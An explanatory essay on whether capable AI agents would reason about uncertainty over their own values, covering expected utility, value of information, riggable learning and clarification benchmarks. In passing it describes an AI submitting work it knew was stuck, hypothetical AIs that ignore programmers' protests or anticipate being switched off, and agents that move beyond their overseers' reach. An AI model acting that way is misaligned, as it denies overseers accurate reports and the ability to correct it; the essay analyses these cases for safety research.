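# Would capable agents reason about uncertainty over their own values?

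## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own values?

Value uncertainty is an agent's uncertainty about what its own values are, what they imply, or what they should be. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, offers many tools to an agent that is unsure of the facts, but it usually takes the agent's values as settled. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe the formal theory of unsettled values as underdeveloped. There is some earlier work. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot treated a person's values as an unknown quantity that the person learns about through experience, and in 1990 the philosopher Isaac Levi modelled choice by people who have not worked out how to trade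 one value against another.

An artificial agent might assign 60% probability to the hypothesis that it wants as many paperclips as possible, and 40% to the hypothesis that it wants humans to flourish. Even if it knew everything about steel, factories and human psychology, it would still not know whether a world full of paperclips would be a success or a waste, because it is uncertain about its own values.

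### Goals, utility and competence

Value uncertainty is uncertainty about an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, rather than its instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a further goal. If an agent's final goal is to make paperclips, getting steel is an instrumental goal, and the agent will drop it if it finds a better material for the wire. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, without changing its final goals. Doubts about instrumental goals are mostly doubts about facts, such as whether steel makes the best wire.

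A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. As the Alignment Forum's article *utility function* explains, an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream itself, not utility, and the number measures how strongly it pursues ice cream relative to other things.

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to it. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The table gives two utility functions she might have.

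| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function 1: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Function 1: leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Function 2: take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Function 2: leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both functions rank being dry with free hands first, being dry with an umbrella second, and being wet last. But the walker should take the umbrella under the first set of numbers and leave it under the second. So value uncertainty can arise even in a very small decision. A walker who knows both the forecast and her own ranking exactly can still be unsure whether to take the umbrella if she doesn't know how much she minds getting wet.

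General competence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. A chess program that can only play chess has very little of it, however well it plays. The definition follows Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which drew on features common to many existing definitions to describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Researchers still work with that formula, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) examines it as one of the main candidates. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a similar sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Neither definition requires the agent to know which goals it has.

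### Five things an agent may be unsure of

An agent may be unsure what it values now, what its values imply, what its goal means in a case nobody foresaw, what another party wants, or what it ought to value. *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* (Sotala, 2012) divides the subject into three categories, and *Value uncertainty* (MichaelA, 2020) divides it into four overlapping ones.

The paperclip agent is unsure what it values now. Something in its make-up inclines it one way or the other, but it cannot observe this directly. Sotala describes a similar problem in humans, who can put parts of their values into words but have no conscious access to the machinery that produces them. Today's language models seem to be in a similar position when predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, for instance how often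 they gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, and asked the models to predict those rates. When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is no relation. Showing it the exact test questions raised the figure to 0.24, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Rates of behaviour are not final goals, so the result bears on values only indirectly. Still, when a system predicts its own behaviour this badly, there is reason to doubt what it reports about the values behind that behaviour.

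An agent can know its values without having worked out what follows from them. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange together and both claim it. Each sees two options, to fight over the fruit or to divide it, and any gain for one looks like a loss for the other. Then they think harder about how they could divide it. The arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastry, so dividing the orange that way gives each of them nearly everything they care about.

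Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5. On reflection, she separates it into a division where she gets the seeds, which she values at 9, and one where she gets only the rind, which she values at 1. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her original 5 was the correct average, but it did not show how much depends on whether she gets the seeds. London and Mohseni likewise require, in their model, that an agent's present valuation of an option equal the average valuation it expects to have after more careful thought. They contrast such agents with an idealised one that has no limits on its thinking and has already valued every option in every detail. That agent would have nothing left to find out, so this sort of uncertainty is a matter of computation, and the arborist's commitments stay the same throughout.

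Sometimes no amount of computation can resolve an agent's uncertainty about its goal, because the goal is underspecified. The agent may know exactly how the goal is worded, but the wording leaves open what would count as achieving it in some cases. Justin Shovelain, in the LessWrong post *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty*, imagines an agent that wants to maximise paperclips and then learns quantum mechanics, in which an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. The goal doesn't specify whether a paperclip in a superposition counts once or many times, because whoever wrote it never considered the question. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies the general problem. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined,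 and the agent has to repair it before it can plan.

The situation is different when an agent's goal depends on what someone else wants. A household assistant whose only final goal is that Maria should get what she wants does not know what that goal requires until it learns what she wants. Most of its evidence will be her behaviour, which is ambiguous. MichaelA asks whether Garry Kasparov's loss to the chess computer Deep Blue shows that he valued losing or only that he did not know how to win. We can tell that he wanted to win only because we already know a good deal about chess players. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour can be incomplete evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a case where a machine learns from a large set of someone's preferences but recovers only part of the person's utility function,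 because one of the relevant circumstances never comes up in the data.

The last item on the list is what one ought to value. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20. She could have a pleasant meal out or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she may buy the meal. Alice could know exactly what she cares about and still wonder whether she cares about the right things. Doubts like hers are normative uncertainty. The book uses "moral uncertainty" for Alice's case and keeps "normative" for a wider class that includes doubts about which theory of rational choice is right.

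Not everyone accepts that uncertainty about one's values is uncertainty about a single thing. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes replacing this idea with three others: uncertainty about the values one would reach after ideal reflection, under-defined values, and uncertainty about the nature of morality.

### How this differs from doubt about facts

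The walker who wonders whether it will rain is uncertain in the ordinary way, because she knows how she would feel about each outcome but not which one she will get. A rough test for separating her case from the others is to describe an outcome to the agent in full physical detail, leaving out only what anyone wants or ought to want, and ask whether it now knows how good the outcome is by its own standards. If it does, its remaining doubts are about facts and predictions. The paperclip agent would still not know, and neither would the assistant that has yet to learn what Maria likes. The arborist would not know either until she had done her thinking.

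Under this test, value uncertainty can still be uncertainty about facts. There is a fact about what Maria wants, and presumably one about what the paperclip agent's make-up inclines it towards. These facts are unusual because learning them changes what the agent aims at, as well as how it should pursue that aim. Whether Alice's question has a factual answer depends on one's view of ethics, and the question about the quantum paperclip may have no answer until somebody makes one up.

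It is cleaner to treat an agent's predictions about its own future values as ordinary predictions than as a form of value uncertainty, which is how MichaelA classifies them. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to love it for its own sake, though they don't especially like children now. These people can be quite sure of their present values while predicting that they will have different ones. Similarly, an agent that expects its programmers to rewrite it tomorrow to care about staples can be certain that it cares about paperclips today.

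People seem to experience uncertainty about the facts differently from uncertainty about how to judge them. Theisen and Germar asked 265 participants to describe a case in which they had been morally uncertain and to rate aspects of it, and found that the two were related but distinct psychological states. Whether an agent should handle them in the same way is a separate question. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli calls the view that it more or less should "moral uncertaintism", and he discusses three serious worries about it in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*.

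A conflict between values is also easy to mistake for uncertainty about them. MichaelA's example is Dana, who wants to maximise welfare and also wants to respect people's rights absolutely. Dana holds both values, so there is no single one that she "really" holds. The numbers 60 and 40 could just as well describe how important two things are to an agent that is certain it wants both.

An agent's weights over its possible goals are degrees of belief because they can change. Shovelain defines goal uncertainty as a set of weights over possible goals together with some mechanism for shifting the weights. Without the mechanism, he argues, the agent has a single goal, the weighted sum of the others. *Moral uncertainty*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, gives an example. An agent's true utility function depends on how a coin landed inside a sealed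 box, and explosives have since destroyed the coin. If the agent is convinced that it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave from then on exactly like an agent with one fixed utility function.

### Being uncertain, representing it, reasoning about it, acting well on it

An agent can be called uncertain about its values when the information it has does not settle what they are. This definition is less demanding than the everyday one, in which uncertainty is a feeling, because the agent need not notice its uncertainty. One commenter on Sotala's post listed ways a person's impression of their own moral state can differ from the reality, and included people who feel certain but would change their minds if they met strong evidence. Blandfort and Pawar report a similar case in a language model. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give up a correct answer under pressure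 0% of the time on every subject, but its measured rates varied by subject. These predictions expressed no doubt, whatever was happening inside the model.

To represent uncertainty about its own values, an agent must contain something that stands for the possibilities, such as probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 attached to two descriptions of what it might want. This representation may have no effect on what the agent does. For example, a programmer could store the probabilities in a file that no other part of the program reads.

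Reasoning begins when the agent uses the representation to draw conclusions. It might ask what evidence would favour the flourishing hypothesis, or which of its decisions depend on the answer. This reasoning doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. The philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts, whom London and Mohseni cite, distinguished people who cannot decide how to reconcile their values from people who have reached a judgement but lack the will to act on it. An agent could also reason well and then apply a bad rule for turning its conclusions into action, or reason so slowly that it misses the chance to act. It is disputed what the 60/40 agent would have to do to act well on its uncertainty.

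An agent's behaviour doesn't reliably show which of these it has. MichaelA describes Eric, who is certain of his values but pretends to be open-minded because he thinks this will make people more likely to adopt them. Similarly, a machine that asks its owner's permission before every irreversible step may seem uncertain about its goals when it asks only because its programmers added a line of code that makes it do so.

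### Where the question came from

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. Much writing about the dangers of AI assumes instead that a very intelligent machine would pursue one well-defined goal very consistently. Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey in which experts ranked people, animals, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence and by coherence, so it recorded their impressions. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog have since set out to measure the effect directly in AI systems.

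Two weeks later, on 24 March, the LessWrong user quetzal_rainbow asked how a superintelligence that started out as a hot mess might reflect on its values and arrive at something consistent. The user suggested that the simplest approach was to treat it as an agent resolving uncertainty about its own preferences. The 60/40 agent comes from that post. This approach assumes there is a single set of values to discover, which an incoherent agent may not have. Shovelain had already wondered whether talk of uncertain goals was just a clumsy way to describe incoherent behaviour.

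Another user, baturinsky, replied that an agent cannot reach a complex goal or carry out a complex plan unless it deals correctly with uncertainty about values, as well as about knowledge and predictions. On this view, an AI would probably have to acquire that ability before it could count as artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level competence).

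## Does reaching a complex goal require handling uncertainty about values?

baturinsky's claim takes up two sentences. Spelled out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent cannot reach a complex goal without handling uncertainty about facts and predictions.
2. It cannot reach a complex goal without handling uncertainty about values either.
3. General competence is the ability to reach complex goals.
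4. So a generally competent AI can handle uncertainty about values.

The conclusion follows only if the argument's terms mean the same thing throughout. "Values" could mean the agent's own values or those of the people it works for. "Handling" uncertainty could mean reasoning about it or just behaving in a way that happens to cope with it. The conclusion is also about what the AI can do, which leaves open whether it will do it.

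The premise about values is also stronger than the argument needs. It covers every complex goal, so a single one that an agent could reach with no doubts about values would refute it. But a generally competent agent has to reach many kinds of goals, so it will need to handle uncertainty about values even if only some of those goals require it. The argument depends on whether any of them require the agent to doubt its own final goals.

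### Facts and predictions

Few people would deny that an agent with a complex goal has to cope with uncertain facts, and there are now theorems to back this up. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that can pursue chains of subgoals. One of their examples is a repair robot that can either fix a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. They assumed that, on every goal with up to n subgoals in a row, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. They then proved that anyone who knows how the agent would act on different goals can work out a model of its environment. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the error in the estimate of P is at most

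√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for chains of 51 subgoals and 0.05 for chains of 201.

The method is to offer the agent two incompatible subgoals and let it pursue either one. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to reach, so we can infer the probabilities from its choices. This doesn't work for an agent that aims only at the next step. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can perform perfectly while its behaviour reveals nothing about those probabilities.

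Their agent sees the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of it or act partly at random, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that agents with a partial view need a certain kind of memory. Suppose two clients send an agent the same request for a conference. Their earlier emails show that one would want an evening session with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two clients, it has to treat them alike, and it will guess right half the time on average. An agent that remembers which is which will guess right 90% of the time, so the agent without that memory loses 44% of the success it could have had. Nayebi's theorem covers hidden circumstances of any kind, and a client's wishes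 are one example.

So the mathematics supports a version of the premise about values, provided the values belong to someone else. An agent can predict what a client wants, and it does worse if it predicts badly. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Nayebi support the same premise about the agent's own final goal, because their agents receive each goal in a form that leaves no doubt about what counts as success. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must track distinctions its goals never test.

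### Organising a conference

Suppose a client sends an AI agent this request: "Please organise a two-day conference on river restoration next May, for about 150 people. The budget is £60,000." The agent will spend months on this and will face several kinds of uncertainty.

| Job | What the agent is unsure of | Kind of doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking a venue | Will the university's main hall be free in May? | Fact |
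| Finding beds for delegates | Is it worth reserving a block of hotel rooms? | Subgoal |
| Spending the last £8,000 | Would the client prefer a famous speaker or travel grants for students? | The client's wishes |
| Opening registration | Do people who watch online count towards the 150? | The client's wishes, which she may not have worked out |
| Settling a dispute | Two organisers want opposite things. Whose wishes count? | Possibly the agent's own final goal |

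The agent can phone the university to find out about the hall. It can decide about the hotel by estimating how many delegates will need a room, and it will drop the idea if the university offers student rooms instead. But the right way to spend the £8,000 depends on what the client cares about, so the agent has to ask her or be good at guessing. Otherwise, it could do everything else perfectly and still give her a conference she didn't want. If she has never thought about online viewers, asking may not be enough, and the agent will have to help her make up her mind.

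If the agent, like Maria's household assistant, wants only for the client to get what she wants, doubt about the £8,000 is also doubt about the agent's own final goal. An agent that wants only its fee treats the client's taste in speakers as another fact that affects its chances of being paid, like the price of the hall. Both agents will ask her the same question and organise the same conference.

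The dispute between the organisers comes closest to a doubt about the agent's own goal. If the agent wants "the client" to get what she wants, its goal may not specify which organiser is the client, or whether her wishes today outrank the ones she will have when the bills arrive. But it can finish the job without answering these questions, for example by following a rule to obey whoever signed the contract. The agent might also hesitate if the client told it to advertise a speaker who hadn't agreed to come, because it might care about honesty as well as about the client. An agent that didn't care about honesty wouldn't hesitate, and the conference would still go ahead, though some delegates might be angry.

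Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *SWE-Clar*, with software instead of speakers and hotel rooms. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, that had each paid at least $4,000. An AI agent received an incomplete request and instructions to clear up whatever was missing. It could question a second AI system, which played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the software passed every acceptance test. Two of the models also did the tasks without talking to the client, and again with the full requirements from the start.

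| | No contact with client | Questions first | Full requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that could ask questions first, passed 67%. The agents sometimes misunderstood the answers they got. When Li and colleagues quizzed them about the requirements afterwards, they were wrong about 2.8 to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

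Agents that couldn't learn what the client wanted failed nearly all of these jobs. This strongly supports the premise about values if those values are the client's, although some of the missing details, such as input formats, hardly count as values. The design didn't involve the agents' own final goals. A model whose goal was to help the client would have needed the same answers from her as a model whose only goal was to pass the tests.

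### Goals with a fixed win condition

Chess is a counterexample to the premise as baturinsky stated it. Beating a strong opponent takes long plans, sacrifices and constant guesses about the other side's moves, so winning is a complex goal by most standards. But the rules define a win, so a chess program can pursue that goal without handling uncertainty about it. The program may be badly wrong about the "value" it assigns to a position, but that value estimates its chances from there, so the uncertainty is about a prediction rather than the goal.

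A defender of the premise can reply that winning at chess is hard to do but easy to define, while running a good hospital or a good conference is also hard to define. Perhaps baturinsky had goals like these in mind. A generally competent agent would certainly have to manage some of them. But a goal can be very complicated to state and still leave no room for doubt. An airline's timetable might have to meet ten thousand conditions, but if they are all written down, precise and consistent, the agent that draws up the timetable knows what it is aiming for. An agent is uncertain about a goal when the statement of the goal has gaps or when the agent doesn't have the full statement.

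Even a gap in the agent's goal may not stop the agent from pursuing it. Shovelain's paperclip maximiser could choose a way of counting paperclips in superposition more or less at random and go on to make an enormous number of them. That choice would be a mistake only if something beyond the agent's current reading of its goal determined the right reading. If a client had ordered the paperclips, her wishes would determine it, and she might complain that the agent had counted wrongly. It is much less clear what would determine the right reading of the agent's own final goals, particularly if training has left them implicit, so an arbitrary choice about those may not be a mistake.

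### Skill, inclination and habit

An agent may be able to find out what someone wants but not do so, even when the job requires it. Li and colleagues instructed their agents to ask questions, whereas Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, let theirs decide when to ask for help. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how short a stop had to be. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description and a way to ask.

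When given full information, the four leading models that Trinh and colleagues tested solved between 75 and 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide whether to ask for missing information, they solved between 4 and 24%. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that an AI grader attributed to alignment rather than logic or tool use, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

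Those results date from April 2026, and newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for the same benchmark, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32. No model in the April paper reached 60, either on tasks solved when it could ask questions or on the measure that combines how many gaps it asked about with how few questions it wasted.

Trinh and colleagues also showed that developers can train a model's inclination to ask questions. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each one that didn't or that repeated an earlier question, with a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, so it seems to have learned a fairly general skill.

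Models don't necessarily gain this skill as they improve at other things. *CLEAT* (2026) compared three sizes of a small language model after training them to ask for clarification. The largest gave the most accurate answers, but the middle one covered the most of what needed clarifying. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested AI search agents and found that noticing an ambiguity and asking a question that resolves it are separate abilities. Prompting the agents to look out for ambiguity helped only partly.

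Models with similar skill can differ greatly in how readily they ask questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several models on programming tasks. With complete instructions, GPT-5.2 solved 88% of them and Gemini 3 Flash solved 87%. The researchers then removed details and let the models question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked something in 81% of its attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On another set of tasks, a short note about the user changed how often a model asked, though the note can't have made the model better at spotting gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described the user as a busy executive, and 266 when they described the user as waiting to answer.

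Models sometimes seem to ask for help out of habit. An agent has a reason to ask before it acts if the answer's value of information, or how much better the agent expects to do by knowing it, is high enough. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports an experiment in which the penalty for consulting an expert was so high that asking was bound to lower a model's score. A model that weighed the penalty against the benefit would never have asked. The seven models tested asked between 20% and 96% of the time, and six of them asked more often at the highest penalty than when there was no penalty for waiting for the expert.

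Habits can still serve an agent well. A conference organiser who always books refundable rooms and always orders a vegetarian option will satisfy many clients without considering what any of them wants. If this counts as handling uncertainty about values, the conclusion of baturinsky's argument becomes easier to defend but less interesting. An organiser with only habits will also fail when a client wants something unusual, which is where general competence is supposed to show. An agent that has to serve a wide range of clients probably needs some way of working out what they want. The theorems of Richens and colleagues and Nayebi support this, but they only show that the necessary information must be somewhere in the agent, not that the agent reasons with it in any way we would recognise.

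### Would an AI that never doubted its own goal be incompetent?

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a truly intelligent AI would also have to doubt its interpretation of its own goal. He criticises a well-known story in which programmers tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, and carries on when the programmers protest. According to Loosemore, the story relies on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which an AI that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, whatever the evidence.

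Loosemore thinks a very intelligent AI couldn't accept this doctrine, because it would know too much about its own limits. Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundary in the world. New information may overturn what it believes, and its probabilities may be wrong. Engineers may be updating its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects. It also has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop. The programmers can tell the AI that the dopamine plan looks like this sort of error, and the story requires the AI to reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore finds it unbelievable that a coherent system could know all this and ignore it. He expects the AI to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take far more of the context into account, which would make it safe. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the paper for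 an online forum, he says only that the AI would probably become safer.

He also rejects Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, because the dopamine AI can count as intelligent under it. He would rather start from what human minds already do. If "intelligence" is defined to include good sense about one's goals, then every intelligent AI will have that good sense. But the definition doesn't settle whether an AI needs that good sense to be good at reaching goals, which was the point of the third premise.

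Rob Bensinger answered an earlier form of the argument in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He quotes Loosemore as saying that an AI which read "maximize human pleasure" in such a twisted way would have been too confused about the world to become powerful. Bensinger replies that the AI need not be confused. It may understand exactly what its programmers meant, even better than they do, but understanding what they want doesn't give it a motive to bring that about. The AI acts on the goal they actually gave it, even when it knows they had a different one in mind. A commenter in the forum thread *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* makes the same point, describing an AI that listens to the protests, believes them and sees that its makers now regard its goal as a mistake.

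Bensinger argues that the natural remedy, making "do what I mean" the goal, has to be built into the AI while it is still too simple to understand the phrase. If people get it slightly wrong, the AI will later be clever enough to see the mistake, but its goals will give it no reason to correct it. He adds that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, whereas caring about what humans want is useful for hardly any, so people could easily build an intelligent AI that doesn't care what they want.

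Part of this reply is out of date. Bensinger was thinking of programmers who write a goal in code for a system that doesn't yet understand language. Today's language models aren't superintelligent, but they have learned what people mean from enormous amounts of text, so a developer can give them an instruction like "do what the client means" and they will understand it. In principle, a system could still understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. Claude's habit of noting that it was stuck and submitting its work anyway is a small example of knowing something without acting on it, though the cause may have been poor follow-through rather than indifference.

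Loosemore discusses an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky that shows where the two sides disagree. Engineers train a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and build it into a very powerful AI. The AI finds that the network also responds to microscopic pictures of smiley faces, and it fills the galaxy with them. If the AI's goal was human happiness, and the network was only its evidence about who was happy, this is an idiotic blunder, and Loosemore is right that a system prone to such blunders wouldn't get far. But if its goal was to produce as many things as possible that the network labels as smiles, it has made no mistake. Even if it is as humble about its own reasoning as Loosemore wants, it will check again whether the network responds to the tiny faces, find that it does, and make more of them. Of the limits Loosemore lists, the most relevant to what a goal means is that abstract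 concepts have unclear boundaries, but a goal defined by the network's output leaves very little unclear.

The smiley-face AI would still need to be good at working out what people want. People could stop it before it reached the galaxy, so it would have to predict what they would pay for, what would frighten them and what would make them switch it off. It could handle uncertainty about human values very well without ever being uncertain about its own.

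## How should an agent act when it is unsure which values are its own?

The usual advice is to treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. The agent rates each act by every utility function that might be its own, multiplies each rating by the probability that the function is the right one, and picks the act with the highest total. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) defends this approach, arguing that both kinds of uncertainty should play the same role in a rational decision. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default for moral uncertainty and call it maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

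One of their examples is Rebecca, who thinks it equally likely that pleasure or self-realisation makes a life good. She can live decadently, shut herself away to study, or take a middle path in which she gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. Suppose each extreme scores 10 on the view that favours it and 0 on the other, while the middle path scores 9 on both. Then each extreme has an expected score of 5, and the middle path has 9. She should take the middle path, although she is certain that one of the extremes would be slightly better. An agent that considered only the act that ranks highest under each possible utility function would overlook this option.

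### Uncertainty that makes no difference

Suppose an agent gives probability p to the utility function U1 and 1 − p to U2, and has to choose an act a. Its expected utility is

p × U1(a) + (1 − p) × U2(a).

We can call that whole expression U3(a). A second agent, certain that its utility function is U3, would give every act the same number as the first agent does, so the two would always make the same choice. This is also true when acts have uncertain outcomes, as long as the probabilities of those outcomes don't depend on which function is right, because averaging over outcomes and then over functions gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order.

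Suppose the agent is 60% sure that it wants paperclips (U1) and 40% sure that it wants humans to flourish (U2). Act A is worth 10 if U1 is its true utility function and 0 if U2 is, while act B is worth 0 under U1 and 10 under U2. The agent therefore rates A at 6 and B at 4. An agent that is sure it cares about both, with a weight of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on human flourishing, would give the same ratings.

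The AI safety researcher Armstrong (2020) argues in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that it makes no difference whether the numbers in such a formula are probabilities or weights if the agent will learn nothing more about its goals, because only the average reward function affects its behaviour. An agent split evenly between R1 and R2 behaves like one that gives 25% to each and 50% to an even blend of the two. It also behaves like an agent split evenly between "1.5 R1 − 0.5 R2" and "1.5 R2 − 0.5 R1", even though each of those functions assigns negative value to one of the two goods. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves a version of this result for agents that act over many steps. If such an agent has no chance of learning its true reward function, it can't do better than maximise the average one.

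### What learning adds

The two agents behave differently when they can learn more before acting. If the 60/40 agent can first find out which function is its own, it will choose the right act and get 10 either way, whereas acting now gets it 6 on average. The information is therefore worth 4, and the agent should give up as much as 4 to get it. The agent that is certain of U3 should give up nothing, because it already knows that A is worth 6 and B is worth 4.

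Imperfect information is worth less. A source that is right 80% of the time raises the expected result to 8, so it is worth 2. A source that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. If it favours U1, the agent will choose A, as it would have anyway, and if it favours U2, the agent will think U1 and U2 equally likely and have no reason to switch. Information about values, like any other information, helps only if it could change what the agent does.

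*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a robot on a grid that doesn't know whether its correct career is banker or doctor. A banker gets a reward of 10 for collecting money, a doctor gets 1 for picking up a stethoscope, and each turn carries a penalty of 0.1. The robot can ask its father or its mother, who will say which career is correct. Suppose it treats the mother's answer as final and thinks both answers equally likely. Before the penalty for turns, going straight for the money earns 5 on average. Asking first earns 5.5, because the robot gets 10 if she says banker and 1 if she says doctor. She is two squares away, so the robot loses 0.4 on the trip there and back, and asking is still slightly better. The gain from asking is small because a robot that wrongly goes for the money misses a reward of only 1.

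Often an agent can't ask and has to decide whether to wait. Suppose both acts are irreversible, each day of delay reduces the 60/40 agent's payoff by 0.5, and each day brings a one in four chance that it learns its true function. Learning it would raise the agent's expected payoff by 4, so waiting one more day gains an expected 1 and loses 0.5, and the agent should wait. It will wait four days on average, losing 2, and end up with an expected payoff of 8. If the daily chance were below one in eight, it should act at once.

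*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a general version of this case. If an agent has a fixed chance of learning the true reward function at each step, its best policy balances the average reward against the ability to do well under many different reward functions later. The lower the chance of learning, the less reward it should give up to keep its options open. The paper also warns that this flexibility can be risky for the people who are supposed to correct the agent, because an agent that goes a long way in search of resources useful for any goal may put itself out of their reach.

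### Does a choice prove anything about the agent's values?

quetzal_rainbow, who introduced the 60/40 agent, saw a problem with this way of choosing. The agent picks A because U1 is more probable. But A is what an agent with U1 would do, and an agent with U2 would do B. So it seems that the agent has to take its own choice as proof of U1 and raise the probability from 0.6 to 1. After a single decision, it would be certain of its values for ever, without having learned anything.

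Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what has gone wrong. It gives the probability of U1 after the agent has seen itself choose A:

P(U1 | A) = 0.6 × P(A | U1) / (0.6 × P(A | U1) + 0.4 × P(A | U2)).

The 60/40 agent chose A by weighing two hypotheses, and it would have weighed them the same way whichever one was true. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, so the formula gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, and the choice is no evidence for either hypothesis. The puzzle gets 1 because it assumes that the agent was certain to choose A if U1 is true and certain not to if U2 is true. That assumption describes an agent whose true utility function controls its choices directly. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely would make the same mistake if she concluded from carrying it that it was going to rain.

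A choice can be some evidence about which function is true if the true function has a little independent influence on the agent's decisions. Suppose it determines one decision in ten without the agent noticing, so that the agent always chooses A if U1 is true and chooses A 90% of the time if U2 is true. Seeing itself choose A should then raise the agent's probability for U1 from 0.6 to 0.625. Choosing B, which has a 4% chance of happening, would prove U2. The weighted average of the two resulting probabilities for U1 is 0.96 × 0.625 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.6, the same as the starting value.

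An agent that expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so it can't foresee which way evidence will move its probabilities on average. Armstrong calls a learning process "unriggable" if this principle holds whatever policy the agent follows. The learning process in the puzzle is riggable, because the agent can make itself sure of U1 by choosing A or sure of U2 by choosing B.

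An agent that could pick its beliefs in this way would make bad decisions. Suppose act C scores 5 under U1 and 1 under U2, while act D scores 6 and 2. D is better whichever function is true. But if choosing C makes the agent certain of U1 and choosing D makes it certain of U2, it will compare C's 5 under U1 with D's 2 under U2 and choose C. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves a related result about methods that let an agent's context shift its credences, or degrees of belief, in different ethical theories. If the context can shift them freely enough, a wide class of these methods will sometimes violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the agent to prefer one act to another whenever the first is better according to every theory it takes seriously.

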